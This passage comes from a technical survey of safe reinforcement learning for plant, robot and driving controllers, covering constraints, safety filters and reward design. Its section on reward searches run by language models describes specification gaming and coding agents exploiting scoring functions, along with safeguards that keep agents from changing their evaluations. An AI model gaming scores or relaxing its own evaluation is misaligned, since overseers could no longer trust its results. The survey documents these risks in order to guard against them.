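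The method is also sensitive to the scale of the reward. Multiplying the rewards by 10 leaves the best permitted controller unchanged, but $\lambda$ must then be 10 times as large to have the same effect, and with the old settings it takes longer to get there. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost's gradient by

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert},$$

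so that $\lambda = 1$ always gives reward and cost equal influence on the update. In their tests with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, training then followed nearly the same course.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weighted sum is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their first reason is that there may be no weight that gives the right answer. Their example is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible for an angle between 0° and 90° while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives 90° for any weight $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0° for any weight above 1, which is needlessly cautious. Weighted sums can miss balanced controllers for the same reason.

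Their second reason is that tuning a penalty weight takes repeated training runs, because its value doesn't show what level of the penalized quantity it will produce. It took seven runs to get a network in which half the parameters were zero.

The third reason matters most for approval. Anyone can check whether a controller stays within a stated limit, and raising that limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

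*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) trains a controller to match the output of a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor to demand while keeping two coolant temperatures within limits. It compares a learned multiplier with five fixed ones on 30 test episodes. The score is the reward for following demand, minus 1 for each violation.

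| Multiplier | Share of time outside the limits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37% | −1,600 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |

The learned multiplier did best, but its lead over the good fixed values may be chance. Raising the fixed multiplier from 0.4 to 0.5 should reduce violations, yet they rose by about as much as the difference in violations between 0.4 and the learned multiplier. Its clearer advantage is that it needed only one training run, while a designer choosing a fixed value could easily have started with 0.1 and needed more runs. Sun and colleagues never let their multipliers fall, which avoids oscillation but can leave the controller stricter than necessary.

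The controller had trained on a fast approximation of the plant. On the full simulator, its commands began to oscillate as a temperature neared its limit, destabilising other parts of the plant. A constraint holds only for the system on which the algorithm measured the cost.

One argument against constraints is that constrained problems are hard to solve. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a constraint met in training may fail on new data. In their own example, the Lagrangian method found the correct angle only with a well-damped proportional-integral update. Their argument against penalties does not cover soft preferences or classical penalty methods, which penalize only the part of the cost above the limit. The failure penalties that Massiani and colleagues studied are closer to classical penalty methods than to a weighted sum, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

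*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for a fixed penalty of this kind over a Lagrangian, though it concerns language models and isn't a reply to Ramirez and colleagues. Its penalty is zero until the expected cost passes the limit. The paper argues that Lagrangian guarantees hold only for an average over the models produced during training, and that nobody deploys that average. However, its own guarantee requires a penalty weight that grows without bound as the permitted violation shrinks, and in practice it uses a moderate weight. *CSPO* (2026) explains why the form of the penalty matters. A smooth penalty, such as the squared excess, generally matches the constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match it with a finite weight, under further conditions. Large weights also make training noisier and controllers overcautious.

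The argument about accountability holds for a plant controller whichever algorithm trains it. The team can write down a cost limit, use a multiplier or a penalty to meet it, and then check the measured cost against the limit.

### Average limits and per-run limits

A constraint can also differ from the criterion, because $J_C$ is an average. The delivery vehicle may spend at most 20 steps per mission in unsafe zones. If it spends 200 steps there on 10% of missions and none on the rest, its average is 20, so it satisfies $J_C \le 20$ even though it breaks the per-mission limit on those 10%.

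The designer can instead constrain the probability that the count in a mission exceeds 20. The cost is then 1 at the step where the count first passes 20 and 0 at every other step, so without discounting its expected total equals that probability. The controller's inputs must also include the running count.

A *tail-risk* constraint limits the average outcome of the worst runs. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of all outcomes. The table compares three vehicles.

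| Steps in unsafe zones | Average | Missions over 20 | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on 10% of missions, otherwise 0 | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| 21 on 10% of missions, otherwise 0 | 2.1 | 10% | 21 |
| 20 on every mission | 20 | 0% | 20 |

Unlike the probability of exceeding the 20-step limit, the average over the worst missions distinguishes an excess of 1 step from an excess of 180. The fraction of missions included in that average has to match the failure rate that the criterion allows. If the vehicle spends 200 steps in the zones on 1 mission in 1,000 and none on the others, the worst 10% of missions average only 2 steps. If the average instead covers the worst 1 in 10,000 missions and is at most 20, then at most 1 mission in 10,000 can exceed 20 steps. Estimating that average takes many runs, because only 1 in 10,000 counts toward it.

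Sun and colleagues started from a probability too. They wanted the reactor to stay within its limits for a whole episode with high probability. They replaced this pass-or-fail goal, which is hard to train on, with a limit on the expected number of violating steps, using the fact that

$$\Pr(\text{any violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violating steps}].$$

Holding the expected number of steps outside the limits to 0.01 per run is safe but can be very strict. If a bad run typically spends 100 steps outside the limits, this constraint allows only 1 bad run in 10,000, although the aim was 1 in 100. The method also used a discounted cost, which counts late violations for less, and a tighter constraint to compensate.

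The test results don't show that the controller met the original requirement. A violation rate of 0.15% over 2,250 steps is an average of 3.4 violating steps per run. That average doesn't determine the probability that a run contains a violation, because the violations could all have come from one of the 30 runs or been spread across all 30.

Other methods set a limit for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use a second network to set a multiplier for each state. They report that the ordinary update makes this network oscillate severely, so they stabilise it with a quadratic penalty that acts before the multipliers have adjusted. If a per-state limit allows some risk, the risk adds up over a run, as in the earlier vessel example.

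### Filters that correct commands

A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine. It checks each command, lets safe ones through and changes the others.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built an early version for neural networks, which they called a safety layer. A small network first learns from recorded data how a command $a$ affects a safety measurement $c$ one step later:

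$$c_{\text{next}} \approx c + g^\top a.$$

The filter then looks for the smallest change to the command that keeps the prediction at or below a limit $C$. If only one limit is at stake, the answer is

$$a^* = a - \mu g, \qquad \mu = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a + c - C}{g^\top g}\right).$$

Suppose the vessel is at 89.5 °C and $a$ is the valve opening, in percentage points, relative to the opening that would hold the temperature steady. Each point below that opening adds 0.1 °C by the next step, so $g = -0.1$. The controller outputs $a = -10$, which would bring the vessel to 90.5 °C. The formula gives $\mu = 50$ and $a^* = -5$, so the filter sets the valve only 5 points below the steady opening, and the predicted temperature is exactly 90 °C.

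Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach targets without touching the walls. With the layer, it never hit a wall in any of ten repetitions. They also tried penalizing positions near the walls, but all six margins they tested led to many violations. This comparison counts violations from the start of training, when a controller can learn about a penalty only by incurring it, so it is weaker evidence of how safe the finished controllers were.

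The layer predicts only one step ahead, which is too late for a machine with inertia. Dalal and colleagues therefore started the corrections some distance from the walls. Predicting further ahead doesn't always help. Miller and colleagues describe the common approach of simulating the experimental controller for a fixed time and switching to a backup if the simulation ends in a violation. If the vessel needs five minutes of full cooling to stop a temperature rise and the simulation covers only one minute, the backup takes over too late to prevent a violation. The sound rule is to switch before the plant leaves the states from which the backup can keep it safe. This rule can be overcautious, because the experimental controller might have passed through some of the forbidden states and returned safely.

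A *control barrier function* builds the warning into the limit. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter requires

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha)\,h_t, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

For the vessel, let $h$ be 90 °C minus the temperature and $\alpha = 0.1$. The temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per step at 80 °C, but only by 0.1 °C at 89 °C, so it never passes 90 °C. This works only if, in every state inside the region, some valve setting satisfies the rule. If the reaction is heating the vessel faster than the valve can cool it, no valve setting satisfies the rule, and the designer needs a different $h$ that takes the rate of heating into account. Finding a valid $h$ is often as hard as designing the controller.

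*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties, constraints and filters on the same tasks. The table gives averages over five random seeds for a cart balancing a pole and a simulated quadrotor.

| Method | Cart: return | Cart: violations | Quadrotor: return | Quadrotor: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 479 | 74 | 0.6 | 2,437 |
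| Penalty | 475 | 19 | 0.1 | 8,391 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 475 | 99 | 0.0 | 262,756 |
| Barrier-function filter | 448 | 44 | 132 | 877 |
| Switch to a backup | 385 | 0 | 18 | 50 |
| Gradual blend with a backup | 478 | 0 | 741 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method had more violations than no protection, presumably because it learns about the limit by exceeding it. The barrier filter also had violations, which shouldn't happen with a valid barrier function and an exact model.

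The last row is the researchers' own method, AutoSafe. It mixes the learned command with that of a backup controller, giving the backup more weight as the safety margin shrinks and full control when no margin is left. Abrupt switching can disrupt learning because many different dangerous proposals lead to the same backup command, so the algorithm gets no information about which of them was closest to being acceptable. When Cao and colleagues gave the cart a target that conflicted with the backup's, the number of interventions under abrupt switching stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. In a blood-glucose task, however, abrupt switching had no violations and a slightly higher return than AutoSafe.

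### Controllers that are all safe

The designer can also restrict the network's choices. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let a network fly a simulated quadcopter only by picking from a table of prebuilt feedback controllers, each designed to keep the aircraft within a safe set of states. They tested the trained network, two versions that sometimes picked controllers at random, and one that always did, running each 40 times.

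| Choice of controller | Average return | Switches per run | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | −1,873 | 27 | 0 of 40 |
| Random 10% of the time | −1,914 | 206 | 0 of 40 |
| Random 30% of the time | −2,143 | 515 | 0 of 40 |
| Always random | −2,353 | 987 | 0 of 40 |

The reward affected efficiency, while the table of controllers provided safety. A badly shaped reward here produces an inefficient flight rather than a crash, so a ranking mismatch matters much less.

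The proof is weaker than the results suggest because it shows only that each controller, if used continuously, keeps the aircraft in a safe set, and that set can differ between controllers. Switching between controllers that are stable separately can make a system unstable. Tsai and colleagues impose a minimum time between switches, a common precaution, but it apparently didn't restrict the random policy, which switched on nearly every one of its 1,000 steps and still had no failures. However, 40 safe runs rule out only failure rates above about 7% at 95% confidence.

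### What run-time protection costs

Most filters and ready-made safe controllers depend on a model of the machine. The fallback controller that Cao and colleagues used came from such a model, and they warn that an inaccurate or overcautious model limits performance. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions it was designed for, but its guarantee no longer applies. If the vessel's filter assumes cooling water below 25 °C, it will still correct commands when the water is at 30 °C, but perhaps by too little.

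Even when a safety filter's assumptions hold, a cautious filter overrides a good controller early and often, while a permissive one lets a bad controller reach the edge of the safe region, where the correction has to be abrupt. The paper proposes adjusting the filter's caution according to an estimate of how far the controller can currently be trusted. This works only if low confidence in the controller actually indicates danger.

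Training with the filter switched on usually improves the combined system. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and restricts the controller as little as possible, training with it leads to the best safe controller. A controller trained without the filter may keep proposing commands that the filter rejects. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and in deployment, so that the controller learns to avoid overrides. In *FAITH* (2026), leaving the filter's effect out of training lowered the return and made safety slightly worse.

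A controller trained with a safety filter can come to depend on it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), one algorithm's controller for a group of three vehicles collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed, and a second algorithm's controller collided in 8.0%. The filter had replaced the first controller's dangerous commands with safe ones during training, so the controller did not learn to avoid them. Extra training that taught the networks to imitate a filtered controller eliminated the collisions, but when the number of vehicles was raised to 16, collisions returned in 2–13% of episodes.

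When return is measured with the filter on, an unsafe controller can therefore score the same as a safe one, but their accident rates differ if the filter sometimes fails. Suppose the filter fails on 1 run in 100, independently of the controller. A controller that needs the filter to prevent an accident on 98% of runs then has an accident on about 1 run in 100, while one that needs it on 1 run in 10,000 has an accident on 1 run in a million. An engineer can tell the two apart by recording how often the filter intervenes and by running each controller in a simulator with the filter off.

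## Rewards derived from formal rules, human judgements or language models

A safety filter can block a dangerous command, but the controller still needs a reward for everything else it does. In most of the work described so far, a designer wrote that reward by hand. A team can also derive it from a formal statement of the requirements, learn it from people's judgements, or have a language model write it. Each approach removes some causes of ranking mismatch and introduces others.

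### Scoring a run against a formal requirement

*Signal temporal logic* is a language for stating requirements on measurements that change over time. Suppose that in a 75-second test of the vessel, the temperature $x$ must always stay below 90 °C and must come within 1 °C of the 80 °C target inside 60 seconds. In the logic, this is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,75]}\,(x < 90)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,(|x - 80| \le 1),$$

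where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point" and $\wedge$ means "and".

The logic also assigns each run a number called its *robustness*. The calculation starts with a margin at each moment, such as $90 - x$ for the limit. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, "at some point" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts.

| Time (s) | Temperature (°C) | Margin below the limit | Margin inside the tolerance |
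|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 4 | −5 |
| 15 | 88 | 2 | −7 |
| 30 | 85 | 5 | −4 |
| 45 | 82 | 8 | −1 |
| 60 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 80.2 | 9.8 | 0.8 |

The smallest margin below the limit is 2, and the largest margin inside the tolerance in the first 60 seconds is 0.6, so the robustness is 0.6, the smaller of the two. A positive score means the run passed. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the size of the score as roughly how far the signal could shift before the verdict changed. Here, every reading could be up to 0.6 °C higher and the run would still pass.

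For a single run, robustness removes the mismatch between a reward summed over steps and a test of the whole run. Even a brief rise to 91 °C makes the score negative, however good the other steps are.

The final score is hard to learn from because it arrives only at the end of a run. A two-hour run with a command every five seconds produces one score for 1,440 commands. After 30 seconds, that score could still be as high as 1, or far below zero if the vessel overheats. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with this by tracking the interval in which the final score must lie.

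That number also depends on the reading at a single moment, which in the table is 60 seconds. The peak could rise from 88 to 89.4 °C, or the reading at 45 seconds could improve from 82 to 81.1 °C, and the score would stay at 0.6. Most improvements and deteriorations therefore leave the learner's reward unchanged. The parts of the requirement also need a common scale, as they do with the smooth minimum.

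Averaging over runs can bring back the ranking mismatch. Suppose one controller scores 0.6 on every run, and another scores 0.9 on 95% of runs and −3 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.705, but fails on 5% of its runs.

Maximising the probability of a pass would avoid this error, but a pass-or-fail signal is even harder to learn from. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, compared this objective with maximising average robustness in two simulated robot navigation tasks. Training on average robustness gave higher robustness and a higher probability of passing. By definition, a controller that maximises the probability of passing passes at least as often as any other, so the result must come from how well the algorithm learned.

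### Ordering safety, target and comfort

In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) turn formal requirements into a reward that gives feedback at every step. The engineer puts each requirement into one of three classes. Safety requirements must hold throughout, the single target requirement states the goal, and comfort requirements should hold as often as possible.

The basic reward is 1 for a step that meets the target and 0 otherwise, and breaking a safety requirement ends the episode. The method then adds guidance in the form of a potential. With one requirement in each class, the potential is

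$$\Psi = S + S\,G + S\,G\,C,$$

where $S$ is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if not, while $G$ (target) and $C$ (comfort) rise from 0 to 1 as the state comes closer to meeting the requirement. Comfort therefore counts for little far from the target, and nothing counts in an unsafe state.

Each comfort requirement adds its own $S\,G\,C$ term, so with several of them the order becomes less strict than it looks. With five, for example, a state with a target score of 0.2 and perfect comfort has a potential of 2.2, which is higher than the potential of 2 for a state at the target with no comfort.

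Comfort requirements changed the trained controllers a lot, even though by the shaping theorem they should not affect which controller is best. The basic reward doesn't include comfort, so the best controller should ignore it. A simulated two-legged walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time when trained with the comfort requirements and 33% of the time when trained without them.

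Two features of the method break the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes no discounting, but the walker was trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential difference that omits $\gamma$, which in effect rewards a high potential throughout the run. The published formula also doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so a controller that crashes loses the potential it had built up. Both departures probably help, because the criteria include comfort and safety while the basic reward covers only the target.

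Returns under different rewards aren't comparable, so Berducci and colleagues evaluated every controller with a score that none was trained on. A run gets 1 for meeting all safety requirements, ½ for reaching the target, and up to ¼ for comfort. A run scores at least 1 only if it was safe, and at least 1.5 only if it also reached the target. An average above 1.5 can still include crashes. If 90% of runs score the maximum of 1.75 and the other 10% crash and score 0, the average is 1.575.

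The researchers therefore also counted successes over 500 runs per task. Each cell below gives the percentage of safe runs, then the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

| Task | Expert's reward | Robustness | Equal weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with obstacle | 87 / 78 | 31 / 0 | 94 / 90 | 92 / 87 |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 98 / 72 | 92 / 0 | 91 / 91 | 91 / 91 |
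| Two-legged walker | 99 / 99 | 96 / 45 | 40 / 40 | 96 / 96 |
| Walker on rough ground | 84 / 29 | 98 / 0 | 7 / 3 | 85 / 85 |
| Driving a lap | 74 / 74 | 38 / 32 | 99 / 69 | 97 / 73 |
| Following a car | 97 / 97 | 94 / 12 | 74 / 73 | 100 / 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 96 / 96 | 97 / 0 | 85 / 73 | 90 / 90 |
| Humanoid robot | 99 / 99 | 99 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 99 / 74 |

Training on robustness usually produced a controller that was safe but never completed its task. It was safe on at least 92% of runs in six of the eight tasks, but in five of the eight it never reached the target. Equal weights worked well in some tasks and badly in others. HPRS was the most consistent of the automatic methods. Berducci and colleagues say it comes within 5% of the best method in every task, but this holds only for a combined measure that includes comfort. On the humanoid, HPRS reached the target safely on 74% of runs,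 compared with 99% for the expert's reward.

Overall comfort figures can also hide a loss on one requirement. In the driving task, adding the comfort requirements raised the share of time with smooth control from 32% to 70%, but the share of time above the minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%.

Prioritising safety in the reward doesn't make a controller safe enough for a plant. In three of the eight tasks, HPRS controllers violated a safety requirement in about 10% of runs or more. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) keeps the same guidance for target and comfort requirements but makes safety a constraint, which is better suited to meeting a specified failure rate.

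### Rulebooks for driving

Self-driving cars have far more requirements, and some of them conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a format used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. A car may therefore cross a double line to avoid a collision, because the rule against collisions has higher priority.

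A rule should also measure how bad a violation is, because sometimes every option violates some rule. Censi and colleagues suggest replacing a pass-or-fail speed limit with the time spent above it, or with that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred.

The priorities can matter more than the measures. In one test, the planning software of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second was given false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. Braking was limited, so the car could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault had higher priority, the planner kept the car in its lane, where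 the impact would be faster but the car would not be to blame.

Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should settle priorities like these after public debate. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

The rulebooks were used to choose between planned routes, not to train a controller. A rulebook can leave two outcomes unranked when nobody has decided between them. Turning it into a reward would remove that option, because a reward gives every outcome a number. Whoever writes the reward therefore has to make those decisions, perhaps without noticing.

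### Learning a reward from people

Some qualities, such as considerate driving, are easy to recognise but hard to write down. A team can instead learn a reward from demonstrations by finding one that scores the expert's behaviour above the alternatives, but many rewards will fit the same demonstrations. For example, if the vessel's operators never let it pass 84 °C, their records are consistent with any reward that penalises 91 °C, whether heavily or only slightly.

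People can also compare pairs of runs. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring run A to run B is

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a run. If A is worth 1 more than B, people should choose it about 73% of the time. The algorithm adjusts a neural network, the *reward model*, until its rewards make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and then trains a controller on the reward model.

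Comparisons can capture an objective that a designer would have left out, but only if the judges can perceive it. Judges watching a video, for example, can't see how hard a robot is gripping.

The reward model can also be wrong where it has little data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a small error in the reward model guarantees a good controller. It measures the error as the average difference from the true reward on the training data, divided by the true reward's range, and measures the controller's *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible controller and 1 for the worst.

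Suppose the true reward for the vessel falls from 1 at 80 °C to 0 at 90 °C and above, and 0.1% of the training data comes from above 90 °C. A reward model is exact below 90 °C but gives a reward of 2 above it. Its average error is 0.001 × 2, or 0.2% of the true reward's range. But the best controller under this model heats the vessel past 90 °C and keeps it there, so the true reward is 0 on nearly every step.

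The reward model's average error stays small because the old controller rarely visited the region where the model is wrong. Training then moves the new controller into that region because the model assigns it too much reward. Fluri and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever some bad controller stays in situations that are rare enough in the data. More data from the old controller wouldn't remove the problem, because those situations would still make up the same share of the data.

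They also prove that if the data covers every combination of state and command, a small enough error guarantees low regret. However, the permitted error shrinks with the frequency of the rarest combination. With a million combinations and a maximum regret of 0.1, their bound requires an average error of at most about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. They show that the bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a better proof could not relax it much.

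Sometimes no dataset is good enough, and Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the condition for this. For the vessel, it can be applied to controllers that hold the valve at one fixed opening. With openings in steps of half a percentage point, there are 201 such controllers, and no two ever use the same command. If at least 100 are bad, at least one of the bad ones must account for no more than 1% of the data. A reward model with an average error of 1% could then be badly wrong about that controller, however the team had chosen the data.

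Penalising distance from a trusted controller helps, but for any fixed strength of penalty, some data still allows a very bad outcome. These worst-case results show that a reward model with a small error can lead to a bad controller, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. They also apply only to a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. A team can instead ask people to judge runs from the new controller, update the reward model and train again, which adds data from the situations the new controller reaches.

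A reward model's accuracy on held-out data from the old controller is therefore weak evidence for approving the new one. The team still has to run the new controller and measure its behaviour directly.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the reward as ordinary program code, which an engineer can read. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later methods follow:

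1. Give the model a description of the task and the simulator's code, and ask for 16 reward functions.
2. Train a controller in simulation on each one that runs.
3. Score each controller on the task, for example by its success rate.
4. Show the model the best reward, with a record of how the score and each reward term changed during training, and ask for 16 new versions.
5. Repeat for five rounds, and run the whole search five times.

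One task could take up to 400 training runs. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Without the record of individual reward terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Researchers have since applied similar loops to systems where failures are more serious. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language-model agent design rewards for robots, traffic signals and a simulated power grid. The agent keeps the full history of earlier attempts and decides which results to study. On the power grid, its average score was 192.8% higher than the average of the methods they compared it with. A grid operator would also need to know how often the controller causes a blackout, which a relative gain in score doesn't measure.

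In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025), a language model wrote a first reward that got a group of robots past obstacles to their destination but didn't account for how its terms affected each other. After feedback from test runs, the model improved the obstacle term. The robots reached a 100% success rate in evaluation sooner than with human-designed rewards.

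Results in driving have been worse. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a reward written by a language model kept collision rates high throughout training because it favoured efficiency over safety. The paper proposes a competing method, so there was little reason to tune this baseline, but the fault is plausible. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average reward produced by its own method fails, so the search has to try many rewards to find a good one.

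### When the evaluation score guides the search

In this loop, the search keeps the reward that produces the controller with the best evaluation score and discards the others, however sensible they look. This directly reduces the mismatch between reward and score. But the score is now a target too, so any gap between the score and what people want can grow in the same way as a gap between reward and score.

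Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their task score may not match human intent. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. The new runner was slower and scored lower than the one trained with automatic feedback, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it, and its gait was safer and more stable.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found more serious cases when it compared several of these methods with equal training budgets. One task was to scratch a patient's itch with a robot arm. A controller from one of the searches earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

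On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained controllers passed the 75% mark, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether training or the benchmark was to blame, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These scored about as well, so the benchmark's score was at fault. The only two raters had also co-written the paper, but a larger panel isn't needed to establish that a controller rocking in place isn't walking.

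Some methods in the comparison used a vision-language model instead of the benchmark score. The model assessed from images whether the controller had completed the task. One of these methods did well overall, and it moved into first place when the benchmark score replaced the vision-language model. This improvement is expected because the benchmark also determines the ranking, so it is not evidence that the resulting behaviour was better.

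A search can also select a controller that was only lucky in testing. Suppose a loop produces 80 controllers, each of which crashes on 5% of runs, and the team tests each one 50 times. Each controller has about an 8% chance of finishing its tests without a crash, so about six of the 80 will look perfect. The search picks one of these and its recorded crash rate is zero, although new tests would show that its true rate is still 5%.

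A false score is more harmful when later attempts build on it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program that exploits its scoring function can become the parent of most later programs. In its system, a separate agent inspects each candidate's code, and candidates that exploit the scoring are excluded. This should catch deliberate tricks, but it could miss a reward that leads to excessive force, since the code for that reward may contain no visible trick.

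Teams protect the score in several ways. Li and colleagues keep training and scoring outside the agent's control, so it can't change the result, but they let it read how the score works. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an agent built a visual reward that detects whether a zip tie is fastened. It could study its failures on a held-out set of images but could not train on them or alter the metric. By studying those failures, it could still adapt to those images. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), which tests agents that improve controllers directly, is stricter because it runs its hidden tests only after the agent has finished.

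In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the agent builds the evaluation, and the researchers freeze it before the search for a reward begins. This stops the agent from relaxing the evaluation to suit its results. But if the agent misunderstood the task, it may make the same mistake in both the evaluation and the reward.

Hidden tests correct for luck and for tuning to particular cases, but not for a score that leaves something out. The robot arm would have failed a test that limited force, but hidden tests that ignored force would not have revealed this. For a safety-critical controller, the people who write the acceptance criteria should therefore keep them separate from the score that guides the search, as the verification team did for the delivery vehicle. The search can use a success rate while the team checks forces, temperatures and the worst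 runs. If the controller fails and the team passes the details back to the language model, those tests have become part of the search, and the next controller needs new ones.

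## Checking a reward before training

A designer can check a reward function before training, because it can score any recorded or imagined run. Testing the controller itself has to wait until after training, which can take days.

The designer first collects runs that cover good, idle, marginal and unsafe behaviour. Some can come from plant records, the existing PID controller or a simulator given random commands. The designer can write others, especially accidents, by hand as a series of temperatures. The designer then adds up the reward for each run, ranks the runs by the evaluation criteria, and looks for pairs that the total reward and the criteria rank in opposite orders.

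The table does this for the cooling vessel, using the reward that is 1 at 80 °C and falls linearly to 0 at 70 °C and 90 °C. A full two-hour run has 1,440 steps. The ranking by criteria puts the hard limit first and closeness to the target second.

| Run | Total reward | Rank by reward | Rank by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: jumps to 84 °C, then falls steadily to 80 °C over ten minutes and stays there | 1,416 | 1 | 1 |
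| Marginal: stays at 88 °C | 288 | 3 | 2 |
| Idle: valve fully open, contents cold, no reaction | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsafe: exactly 80 °C for 100 minutes, then a runaway past 90 °C ends the run | 1,200 | 2 | 4 |

The runaway scores higher than both the marginal run and the idle run. Subtracting 1,500 for passing 90 °C lowers its total to −300, and all six pairs are then in the same order under the reward as under the evaluation criteria.

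### Eight checks on published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues present eight checks based on comparisons like these. They reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

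| Check | What to look for | Result for published rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a style of driving instead of its outcome, with no safeguard | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed a safeguard |
| Order of preference | A worse run that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A break-even accident rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
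| Loopholes | Bad behaviour by a trained controller that raises its reward | One mild case |
| Missing terms | An outcome that matters but has no term | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | A reward tuned until the controller behaved well | 8 of 8 whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, time step or ending conditions, for example | 9 of 10 |

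The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. A widely used reward from the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress but subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. Of the seven rewards that failed this check, six were for ordinary driving and one came from a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

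The loophole check normally starts from a trained controller, but a designer can apply the same idea before training. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run with an undesirable feature, changing it just enough to remove that feature, and comparing how the reward scores the two runs. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the feature.

### The accident rate that a reward accepts

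Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 100 for a crash. Crashing then raises a car's score whenever it allows more than 100 extra metres of progress. Driving 150 metres and then hitting a wall scores 50, while staying parked scores 0. Over many trips, the total is positive as long as the car averages more than 100 metres per crash. If the reward instead subtracts 1 point per metre driven, and the car can carry on after a crash, crashing raises the score whenever it saves a detour of more than 100 metres.

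For rewards with more terms, Knox and colleagues compare three runs. If the return $G$ of an idle run lies between those of a crash and a success, there is a success rate $p$ at which driving and staying idle are worth the same:

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

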